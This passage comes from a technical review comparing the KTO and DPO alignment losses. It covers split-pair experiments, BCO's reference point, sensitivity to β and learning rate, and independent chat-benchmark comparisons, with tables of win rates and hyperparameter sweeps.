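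The second test trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant. Keeping one response per prompt (one-y-per-x) removed 72% of the training data, so each prompt had supplied about 3.6 labelled examples on average. GPT-4 preferred the one-y-per-x KTO model's response to the dataset's 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO trained on all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the 3.1-point gap between one-y-per-x and DPO is about equal to its standard error. This is good evidence that KTO can work with far less data here, but weak evidence that it still beats DPO when trained on less.

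In a third experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed desirable responses from the data for Llama 7B. In the most extreme run, they discarded 90% of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones, which left nine in ten undesirable responses without a preferred counterpart. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and left $\lambda_U$ at 1, so the remaining desirable responses had slightly more total weight than the undesirable ones. The resulting model still outperformed the one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

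These experiments answer the question about hidden benefits fairly well, but they do not measure how much the comparison itself contributes. Standard KTO already ignores the pairing, so removing one response from each pair changes the amount of data and the balance of labels within each prompt. The third experiment also changes the λ weights, and every comparison with DPO changes the shape of the loss. If the shape of KTO's loss adds ten points on a benchmark and losing the comparison subtracts three, KTO will still score seven points higher than DPO.

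A cleaner test would keep the responses and the curve fixed and change only whether the loss compares the two responses with each other. The KTO variant with −log σ comes close, because it has DPO's curve but compares each response with $z_0$. It scored almost exactly like DPO on UltraFeedback, so removing the comparison between responses seems to have had little effect on performance there.

### Recovering the comparison with a better reference point

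Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how the loss on split responses relates to DPO's. Their method, BCO, trains the model as a classifier that should give thumbs-up responses a high implied reward and thumbs-down responses a low one. It uses −log σ and a reference point δ. For a split pair, let $a = \beta(r_w - \delta)$ and $b = \beta(\delta - r_l)$. Their sum is β times the gap, so δ drops out of it, and

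$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = \underbrace{1+e^{-(a+b)}}_{\text{DPO}} + \underbrace{e^{-a}+e^{-b}}_{\text{error}}$$

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the loss on the two separate responses, and the logarithm of the part marked DPO is the DPO loss. The error is always positive, so the split loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing the split loss also limits the DPO loss.

The bound can be loose. For implied rewards of 20 and −5, with β at 0.1 and δ at 0, the DPO loss is 0.08 and the split loss is 0.60. If both rewards rise by 30, the DPO loss stays at 0.08 while the split loss rises to 2.59. Shifting both of a prompt's rewards by the same amount can therefore give a model a high split loss even when its DPO loss is low.

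Jung and colleagues show that the error is smallest when δ lies halfway between the two implied rewards. In the example, that δ is 7.5, which reduces the split loss to 0.50. If δ were set to each pair's own midpoint, the split loss would depend only on the gap, as DPO's does, and prompt-level shifts would have no effect. But finding that midpoint requires knowing which two responses belong together. With split data, BCO has to use a single δ, halfway between the average implied reward of all thumbs-up responses and that of all thumbs-down responses.

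They tested this on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback with two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, and GPT-4 was the judge. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved on the SFT model's win rate by only about half as much as DPO did. The classifier loss with δ fixed at zero also did worse than DPO. Using the estimated δ clearly improved the classifier, which then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset: StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback.

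Since this classifier never compares the two responses to a prompt, a single well-chosen reference point seems to recover most of what splitting loses. The KTO result on Anthropic-HH also contradicts the claim that KTO matches or beats DPO on split pairs. However, that result comes from a comparison that used the same settings across methods, and the researchers who ran it had a rival method to promote.

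KTO's reference point may be part of the problem. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) attributes BCO's advantage to a less biased reference point that preserves useful gradients for all examples. Unlike KTO's $z_0$, BCO's δ can also be negative. Jung and colleagues had already run SFT on the preferred responses, so the probabilities of those responses had little room to rise, while the probabilities of the rejected responses could fall a long way. The midpoint between the two groups' average rewards would then probably be negative, a value $z_0$ cannot take.

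### Paired and separate losses after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of shared settings by tuning each method separately, over at least six values of β and four learning rates. It compares four losses that subtract one response's score from the other's with four that score each response on its own, all trained on the same preference pairs. It does not include KTO, but APO-Zero, one of the four losses that score each response on its own, is identical to KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero, apart from a constant that does not affect training.

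The chat experiments used UltraFeedback. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard win rates were as follows.

| Comparison within the pair | Win rate | Separate scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |

All four methods with paired losses beat all four with separate losses. If the eight methods were divided at random into two groups of four, the four best would all land in the paired group once in 70 times (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same result with Mistral 7B on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

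But DPO led APO-Zero by only 1.7 points, and their confidence intervals overlap. APO-Zero also lacks KTO's running estimate of $z_0$, which helped a little in the KTO paper's own experiment. So the evidence that paired losses do better as a group is much stronger than the evidence that DPO beats KTO.

ORPO and ASFT provide the best isolated test of comparing the two responses in a pair directly. In this study both started from an SFT model, scored a response by its odds and used −log σ. ORPO subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's before applying −log σ, whereas ASFT applies it to each score separately. ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard, a far larger lead than DPO's over APO-Zero. Part of this lead may be due to ASFT's fixed reference point, which is set where the average token has a probability of one half, whether or not this suits the data. ASFT's poor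 result is consistent with Jung and colleagues' finding that methods that treat the scores separately need a well-placed reference point.

The pattern did not appear in the tasks that were easiest or hardest for the models. Llama 3.2 3B summarised Reddit posts about equally well after DPO and APO-Zero. On 500 posts, GPT-4o rated its summaries better than the reference ones 91.2% of the time after DPO and 92.6% after APO-Zero. Results were mixed when the same small model was trained on UltraFeedback.

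Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the pull on each prompt's average score. They argue that separate losses use some of the model's capacity to correct that average, leaving less for the pairs it still ranks wrongly. Easy tasks leave capacity to spare, and on very hard ones the model makes little progress with either kind of loss, so the difference appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They support the idea with small controlled experiments and an analysis of real data. A simpler explanation is that benchmarks separate methods poorly when nearly every response wins, as in the summarisation test, or when few do, as on Arena-Hard, where the 3B model's win rates were below 7%.

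### When the preferred response is good

Splitting preference pairs may be a problem partly because "preferred" need not mean "good". If so, KTO should compare better with DPO when the preferred responses are better than the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran a relevant experiment. They are not fully independent of KTO's authors, since they worked at or with Contextual AI and two of them also co-authored the original KTO paper.

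They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In two of the sets, a judge chose the better of two responses, which came either from other models or from Llama itself. In the other two, a stronger model supplied the preferred response, by revising Llama's answer or by writing a new one. Their version of KTO loads both responses to a prompt together but scores each separately against the KL divergence, so neither response affects the other's loss term. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each training run. Each cell gives two figures, one for the June 2024 version of the test and one for the August 2024 version.

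| Source of the preferred response | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, chosen by a judge | −0.74 / +2.85 | −2.89 / +1.18 |
| Llama itself, chosen by a judge | +0.56 / +2.71 | −0.51 / +1.13 |
| Stronger model, revising Llama's answer | −1.68 / +2.77 | +0.79 / +2.92 |
| Stronger model, writing a new answer | −6.94 / −4.40 | −5.21 / +0.50 |

DPO did better on both versions of the test when a judge had chosen between existing responses, most of which were worse or only slightly better than what Llama could write, while KTO did better on both when a stronger model had written the preferred response. The sizes of the gaps mean little, because one is only 0.15 points and each row compares a single training run per method at a shared learning rate and β. Their direction fits the account of splitting, in which labeling a response "desirable" helps more when the response is actually good.

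APO-down was the best objective on average for the first set, whose preferred responses came mostly from weaker models. It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. KTO cannot do this with split pairs, because it treats every preferred response as something to imitate.

### When good and bad responses answer different prompts

After ordinary preference pairs are split, each prompt still has one desirable and one undesirable response, so the model cannot predict the label from the prompt alone. Feedback from a real chat service does not guarantee this balance. If a model writes well but programs badly, writing prompts will get most of the thumbs-up and programming prompts most of the thumbs-down. Training on these labels can make the model less likely to give any normal answer to a programming question, including a correct one.

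Jung and colleagues tested this by varying the share of training data that came from prompts with both a desirable and an undesirable response, while keeping the total number of responses constant. The remaining desirable responses all came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the undesirable ones from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. With the share at 25%, the design gives seven undesirable FLAN responses for every desirable one. At that share, the KTO model did worse on FLAN prompts than the SFT model it had started from, as did the BCO classifier without any correction for the prompts.

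The full BCO method includes such a correction. It trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the feedback will be positive, then gives more weight to thumbs-down responses on prompts that usually receive thumbs-up. With this weighting, the model stayed above the SFT baseline on FLAN.

They also simulated feedback on three individual chat models, counting an UltraFeedback response as desirable only if its helpfulness score was 5. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three resulting datasets. DPO could not be tested because the datasets contained no pairs. The result still suggests that tests on split pairs overstate how well KTO works on real thumbs-up data, since splitting pairs gives every prompt an even balance of labels.

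## Sensitivity to beta and learning rate

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for DPO and KTO in their main experiments. These settings can affect a model's score more than the choice of loss does, so other values might have changed which method scored higher.

### Hugging Face's scan of β

In early 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO at ten values of β: 0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. It used two 7B models, the SFT version of Zephyr, which it trained on UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes, which it trained on pairs from OpenOrca. It scored all 60 training runs on MT-Bench. It ran KTO in the DPO training script, using a version adapted to preference pairs.

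On Zephyr, DPO and KTO both did best at a beta of 0.01, the lowest value in the scan. On OpenHermes, each did best at a different, larger value. Hugging Face concluded that DPO and IPO perform about equally well and that both beat KTO on paired data.

The first version of these results ranked IPO last. Hugging Face then found that its code summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of averaging them, as IPO requires, and repeated the IPO runs. The mistake resembled a badly chosen β, because summing instead of averaging changes IPO's fixed target by a factor of about 200 for responses of 200 tokens.

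The verdict against KTO deserves only moderate weight. Picking the best of ten β values on a test as small as MT-Bench makes the result depend partly on luck. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter article on scaling DPO to 70B parameters, researchers often regard MT-Bench differences of the size found in Zephyr's original tuning as noise. The scan also varied β without varying the learning rate. Its more reliable finding is that the best β depends on the model and the data, and can differ between DPO and KTO even with the same model and data.

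### How β changes DPO

A more recent sweep shows how much a poor β can lower DPO's scores. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a way of adjusting β during training. As a baseline, they trained ordinary DPO at five fixed values of β. They ran SFT on the Llama 3 8B base model with UltraChat, then DPO with UltraFeedback, with the learning rate fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The last column gives the gap in implied reward at which DPO converges if 60% of annotators prefer one response to the other.

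| β | Length-controlled | Raw | Target gap for a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 17.7% | 40.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 4.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 6.6% | 3.9% | 0.5 |

The SFT model scored 6.8% (3.7% raw) before any preference training. DPO therefore produced no measurable gain at β = 0.8, and at β = 0.1, the value in the KTO paper, its gain was less than a sixth of that at β = 0.01.

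Each target gap is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the majority share. This is the log of the factor by which DPO shifts the odds between two contested responses. A gap of 0.5 therefore means training multiplies the preferred response's relative probability by only about 1.7, which changes the model very little.

Each pair in UltraFeedback has one label, so the 60% majority is only an illustration, but the strength of DPO's updates shows a similar pattern. That strength depends on σ(−β × gap), which starts at 0.5. Qu and colleagues found that by the end of the run at β = 0.01 it had fallen to 0.34, which corresponds to a gap of about 65. At β = 0.1, the same gap would reduce it to 0.0015, and DPO would have almost stopped learning from such a pair long before the gap grew that wide.

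Changing β partway through training helped little unless the change responded to the model's progress. Three schedules fixed in advance scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, against 19.2% for a constant β of 0.01. The adaptive method reached 22.7%, but it too did worse from a high starting value, scoring 15.2% when β began at 0.8.

The study also trained a KTO model, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.9%. DPO at β = 0.01 led it by 2.3 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. Against DPO at β = 0.1, KTO would have led by 8.2 points, more than five standard errors. Changing DPO's β alone can therefore turn a slight deficit for KTO into a clear win. With Qwen3 8B as the base model, DPO and KTO tied at 17.2%.

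Qu and colleagues do not report which β they used for KTO, so it is unclear how well they tuned it. In their DPO sweep, the best β was the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might do better.

### How β changes KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a smaller sweep for KTO. On GSM8K, the score was 54.0 at β = 0.01, 53.5 at 0.1 and 45.0 at 0.5.

The scores at the two lower values are indistinguishable. If the test used 200 questions, which seems likely from the scores, they differ by one correct answer, and the drop at 0.5 is 17 answers, or about 1.7 standard errors. That drop is only weak evidence by itself, but the shape of the loss gives a reason to expect it. For a desirable response whose implied reward has fallen to −20, with $z_0$ at 0, KTO's curve is 99% as steep as at the start of training when β = 0.01, 42% as steep when β = 0.1, and about 0.02% as steep when β = 0.5. With a high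 β, KTO nearly stops correcting a response after the model has moved only slightly in the wrong direction.

Even at β = 0.5, KTO scored 5 points above DPO's 40.0 at β = 0.1, a lead of only about one standard error. The sweep suggests that KTO loses little on this task when β rises from 0.01 to 0.1, whereas the same change cut DPO's win rate by more than half in the Llama 3 runs. The two results come from different models and benchmarks, so they do not prove that DPO is more sensitive to β. If it is, using β = 0.1 for both methods favours KTO.

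### The learning rate

DPO was hard to use at first partly because people trained with learning rates that were too high. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO spread once developers had worked out suitable data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". Interconnects likewise describes the right learning rate as necessary for scaling up DPO.

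KTO seems to need a higher learning rate than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. For an 8B model, that means 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO where DPO would use 5 × 10⁻⁷. They did not follow this advice in their main experiments.

KTO's smaller gradients may partly explain the advice to use a higher learning rate than for DPO. When training begins, the gradient from each response is half as large in KTO as in DPO at the same β. A KTO batch also contains half as many responses as a DPO batch with the same number of examples, because each DPO example contains two. With plain gradient descent, smaller gradients call for a higher learning rate. But AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most constant factors of this kind. The advice therefore rests more on experience than on this arithmetic.

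AdamW also makes it harder to treat β as another learning rate. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks DPO's initial gradients tenfold, but the optimiser largely cancels this. The lower β still lets the model move further before the loss flattens out, whereas the learning rate controls how fast it moves. In one pass through a dataset, either the number of steps or the flattening of the loss may limit how far the model moves, and a search that varies only one of the two settings cannot show which one did.

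### Whether good settings transfer

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO settings tuned on a small model can be reused on larger ones. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, each with the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β, and added further combinations where a model seemed to need them. They evaluated the results on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers, such as GSM8K.

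On the 4B model, the best and worst settings differed by 295 points in Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons. With that gap, the best model would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. By comparison, DPO's whole improvement over SFT was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

The table gives the best learning rate and β for each size. The main experiments used the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. The last column comes from repeating them on UltraFeedback with only the nine shared combinations.

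| Model | Chat benchmarks | All eleven | All eleven, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate for the smallest model was 20 times the best rate for the three largest. Rankings of the nine shared settings agreed fairly well between the 0.6B and 1.7B models (rank correlation 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so a setting that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one. The setting chosen at 1.7B was the worst available at 4B when judged on all eleven benchmarks.

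Settings transferred just as poorly between datasets. At 8B and 14B, the best shared setting for Dolci was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback, and vice versa. Mahadik and colleagues caution that many of the best values lie at the edge of the tested range, so the optimum may lie outside it. They also trained each setting with only one seed, and their two judge models produced different rankings at 0.6B.

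The UltraFeedback column seems to conflict with the Llama 3 sweep, where β = 0.01 was far better than 0.05 on the same dataset. The learning rates may explain the difference, since the Llama runs used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the best Qwen3 runs used a rate eight times higher. If a higher rate moves the model faster, a higher β may be useful to restrain it. This is a conjecture, because the models and benchmarks also differ, but if it is right, β = 0.1 could be a poor choice for DPO mainly when the learning rate is low.

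None of these runs used KTO. Its loss depends on β in a similar way, and its best β probably also changes with the model and the data, though not necessarily in the same way as DPO's. This possibility weakens the claim that KTO's advantage grows with model size, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used one shared setting across all seven model sizes. If the best settings for the two methods shift differently as models grow, the gap between them would change with size even if the two losses were equally good.

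### Which method the shared settings favoured

The original comparison used a learning rate suited to DPO and a β that may have suited KTO. These biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

There is good reason to suspect that β held DPO back in the KTO paper's Zephyr experiment, where DPO with β = 0.1 raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 score only from 6.4 to 7.8. In the Llama 3 sweep, DPO raised the score from 3.7 to just 5.8 with the same β, but to 17.7 with β = 0.01. On GSM8K, DPO added one point to Zephyr's score, but in Qu and colleagues' main comparison, which used β = 0.01, it raised Llama 3's score from 49.2 to 55.0. KTO reached 53.4 there, so it no longer had its large lead in mathematics. The base model was also different, so β may not be the whole explanation.

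An experiment in the KTO paper also fits this suspicion. Before introducing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with three other methods on the Pythia and Llama models, keeping all settings the same except those unique to a method. For models up to 7B parameters, preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT. They suggest that stronger base models, or SFT data less similar to the preference data, would have left more room for improvement. A β that kept DPO close to the SFT model would also have limited DPO's gain.

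The learning rate, by contrast, may have put KTO at a disadvantage. If KTO works best at up to ten times DPO's rate, it matched or beat DPO while undertrained, and a higher rate might have widened its lead. A low rate could also explain some of KTO's poor results elsewhere. Jung and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, which is at the bottom of the range recommended for KTO if DPO's rate is taken to be 5 × 10⁻⁷. Neither KTO's weak result on Anthropic-HH nor the Zephyr result can therefore show which loss is better.

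The evidence on β is stronger than the evidence on the learning rate because it includes a controlled sweep with a large effect. For the learning rate, there is a recommended range for KTO but no measurement of how much worse KTO performs at DPO's rate. The Zephyr experiment probably exaggerated KTO's advantage over a well-tuned DPO, but finding out by how much would require sweeping β and the learning rate for both methods.

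### What a fair search needs

A fair test requires searching learning rate and β together, separately for each method, base model and dataset. For an 8B model, a reasonable minimum would be three learning rates (5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), or nine runs per method. This grid includes the learning rates that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for each method. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the search should continue beyond it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can stay at their default for split pairs.

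A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for each method. Qu and colleagues put the standard error of an AlpacaEval 2 score at 1.0 to 1.2 points. If nine settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the nine scores will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or roughly 1.6 points. A method tried at nine settings would therefore appear to beat an equally good method tried at one setting by that much. Because the models answer the same prompts, their errors are correlated and the actual advantage is somewhat smaller.

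Loss on held-out data is a poor guide to the best setting, although it takes little compute to measure. Mahadik and colleagues found that the DPO setting with the lowest loss was on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst on chat benchmarks. One problem is that β enters the loss directly, so the same model with a reward gap of 5 has a DPO loss of 0.47 if β is 0.1 and 0.67 if β is 0.01. DPO losses also can't be compared with KTO losses.

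Researchers should therefore choose settings using the same kind of task as the final test, but with different questions. Chat and mathematics may need separate searches. For Qwen3 4B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the tests with fixed answers. A comparison that tunes both methods for chat and then reports GSM8K partly measures how well each method's chat settings suit mathematics. Researchers should then retrain each method at its best setting with at least two more seeds, to check that the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between runs.

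This is feasible for academic groups at the 8B scale. In their Llama 3 and Qwen3 experiments, Qu and colleagues completed a run of their DPO variant on UltraFeedback in under two hours on four H200 GPUs. At that rate, 18 search runs and four repeats would take less than 176 GPU-hours, plus some extra for KTO's additional pass through the model.

Partial runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that results after about 30% of training had rank correlations with the final results of 0.85 or more for the three smaller Qwen3 models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. Stopping the weakest settings at that point would be reasonable, at least for DPO. KTO may need a separate check, because its reference point changes during training. More elaborate search algorithms helped only slightly. In simulations with a budget of eight full-run durations on two parallel workers,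 the best one improved on random search by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used nearly this design, but with APO-Zero in place of KTO. DPO led by 1.7 points in their Arena-Hard test, much closer to parity than the Zephyr result, which favoured KTO, or the Anthropic-HH result, which favoured DPO.

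## Chat benchmarks run by other groups

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave DPO and KTO the same settings, so their results don't show which method does better when each is tuned separately. Meng and colleagues did tune them separately, as baselines for their own method, SimPO, and DPO mostly scored higher than KTO on chat benchmarks.

### Four starting models

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each from two starting points. In the base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat with SFT, then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. This is the Zephyr recipe, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had also used to test KTO. In the instruct settings, they started from the instruction-tuned models released by Mistral and Meta.

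Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the researchers made new pairs for the instruct settings. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train. A ranking model, PairRM, scored the five. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

DPO and KTO had the same search ranges, with β at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and a learning rate of 3, 5, 6 or 10 × 10⁻⁷, giving 12 combinations per method in each setting. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ stayed at 1. After preliminary runs, every method used a batch size of 128 and one pass through the data.

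| Setting | Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | Start | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| | KTO | 13.1% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Mistral instruct | Start | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
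| | KTO | 24.5% | 23.6% | 17.9% | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 base | Start | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| | KTO | 14.2% | 12.4% | 12.5% | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 instruct | Start | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| | KTO | 33.1% | 31.8% | 26.4% | 8.2 | 6.9 |

DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than KTO in all four settings, by 2.0, 2.3, 4.0 and 7.2 points. KTO improved every starting model, but by only half to three-quarters as much as DPO did.

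The raw win rates of these models have standard errors of 0.9 to 1.4 points. If the length-controlled rates are about as precise, DPO's leads on the two Mistral models are 1.2 and 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so either could be due to chance. Its leads on Llama 3 are 2.7 and 3.6 times the standard error, so they are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Where the measures disagree

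On Arena-Hard, KTO led by 1.6 points in the Mistral instruct setting, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (16.1 to 20.3 for KTO, 15.2 to 18.0 for DPO). DPO led in the other three settings by 3.4 to 6.2 points, and each lead was more than twice the standard error implied by the intervals.

Answer length explains some of the differences between measures. In the Mistral base setting, KTO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 23% shorter than DPO's, and the length correction cut DPO's lead from 3.4 points to 2.0. KTO's answers were also 24% shorter on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, so some of DPO's 4.8-point lead there may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. In the other three settings, KTO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly longer than DPO's, and the correction widened DPO's lead by about a point.

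The MT-Bench results are inconclusive. KTO scored higher in three of the four settings with GPT-4 as judge, but DPO scored higher in three with GPT-4 Turbo. The two judges ranked the methods differently on both Llama 3 models. Meng and colleagues consider GPT-4 Turbo the more accurate judge, but most of the gaps are 0.1 or 0.2 points, and MT-Bench barely separates methods.

DPO's advantage also mostly disappears on tests with fixed answers. Meng and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, which cover general knowledge, science questions, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. On average across the five tests, KTO led by 1.8 points in the Mistral base setting and by 0.2 or less in the Mistral instruct and Llama 3 base settings, while DPO led by 0.9 on Llama 3 instruct. So compared with KTO, DPO made these models better at producing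 answers that a judge model rates highly, but brought no general gain in knowledge or reasoning.

### The Zephyr result reversed

The Mistral base setting nearly repeats the KTO paper's Zephyr experiment. Both used the same training data, a single pass over it and a sampling temperature of 0.7, and their starting models had nearly the same raw win rate. But KTO and DPO ranked in the opposite order.

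| Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, shared settings | 6.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Meng and colleagues, separate tuning | 6.2% | 12.5% | 9.1% |

Each gap between DPO and KTO is more than twice its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. DPO's improvement is easy to explain because the search included values of β below 0.1. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β can raise the AlpacaEval score in this setting, as it did in the Llama 3 sweep by Qu and colleagues.

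KTO's decline is stranger, because tuning should not make a method worse. The search covered β = 0.1 and a typical DPO learning rate, so it probably included something close to the original configuration. One known difference is the optimiser. Ethayarajh and colleagues used RMSProp, whereas Meng and colleagues trained every method with Adam, a related optimiser that also averages the gradients over recent steps. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the drop. Another possibility is that Meng and colleagues chose KTO's settings by length-controlled win rate and ended up with a model whose short answers do badly on raw win rate.

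The reversal is the clearest evidence so far against the general claim that KTO matches or beats DPO on split pairs. It also shows that KTO's score can differ by several points between laboratories, and neither laboratory has identified why.

### How fair was the search?

Meng and colleagues wanted SimPO to win, and their search ranges allow 48 combinations for it but only 12 each for DPO and KTO, so its lead over both may be somewhat inflated. They had much less at stake in how DPO and KTO ranked against each other. If anything, they had an incentive for DPO to do badly, because one of their main results is that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. DPO beat KTO even though a badly tuned DPO would have made that margin larger.

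The choice of learning rates may also have put KTO at a disadvantage, even if unintentionally. The search stopped at about 1 × 10⁻⁶, where the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO begins, so it covered only the bottom edge of that range. The search range suited SimPO, whose selected rates in the four settings were 3, 5, 6 and 10 × 10⁻⁷, and it probably suited DPO too, because the two methods are similar. The SimPO paper lists the selected settings only for SimPO, so readers can't check whether KTO did best at the highest rate tested.

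If the learning rate was too low, KTO would not have moved far enough from the starting model. The Mistral base results fit this, since KTO's answers averaged 1,144 characters, between the SFT model's 914 and DPO's 1,477. On Llama 3 base, however, KTO's answers were slightly longer than DPO's and KTO still lost, so a low learning rate is at best part of the explanation.

The sampling temperature gave DPO another small advantage. Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures for DPO on Llama 3 base, then used the one they picked for every method in both Llama 3 settings. This cannot explain all of DPO's lead, because temperature had no effect on Arena-Hard, where the models always generated their most likely next token. DPO still beat KTO there by 3.4 and 6.2 points on the two Llama 3 models.

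The experiment is therefore a fairer test than the original, but it is still not ideal because it compares a well-tuned DPO model with a KTO model whose tuning may have missed the best learning rate.

### Better labels helped DPO more

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 instruct experiment, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. ArmoRM's new rankings changed which responses formed the pairs.

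| Ranking model | Measure | DPO | KTO | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3% | 33.1% | 7.2 |
| ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2% | 34.1% | 14.1 |
| PairRM | Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 26.4% | 6.2 |
| ArmoRM | Arena-Hard | 35.2% | 27.3% | 7.9 |

The better rankings raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and KTO's by 1.0, so KTO fell further behind DPO. Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that differences between methods shrink as the data improve, which is true of DPO, IPO and SimPO on some measures.

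This is close to a direct test of the KTO paper's prediction that DPO does better when preferences contain little noise. The result fits, though other explanations are possible. KTO may have been undertrained in both versions, which would have limited any gain from better labels. ArmoRM's preferences may also be closer to the GPT-4 Turbo judge's than PairRM's are, and DPO may be better at learning them.

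The self-generated pairs may also matter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues likewise found DPO ahead of KTO when a judge picked the better of two responses from the model itself. Llama 3 could already write the best of its five responses, so labeling that response desirable is less informative than comparing it with the worst.

### Skipping SFT on Mistral

Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed, based on results from two Llama models, that a capable pretrained model can skip SFT and go straight to KTO. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University, who had no method of their own to promote, tested this claim on Mistral 7B in *Insights into Alignment* (2024).

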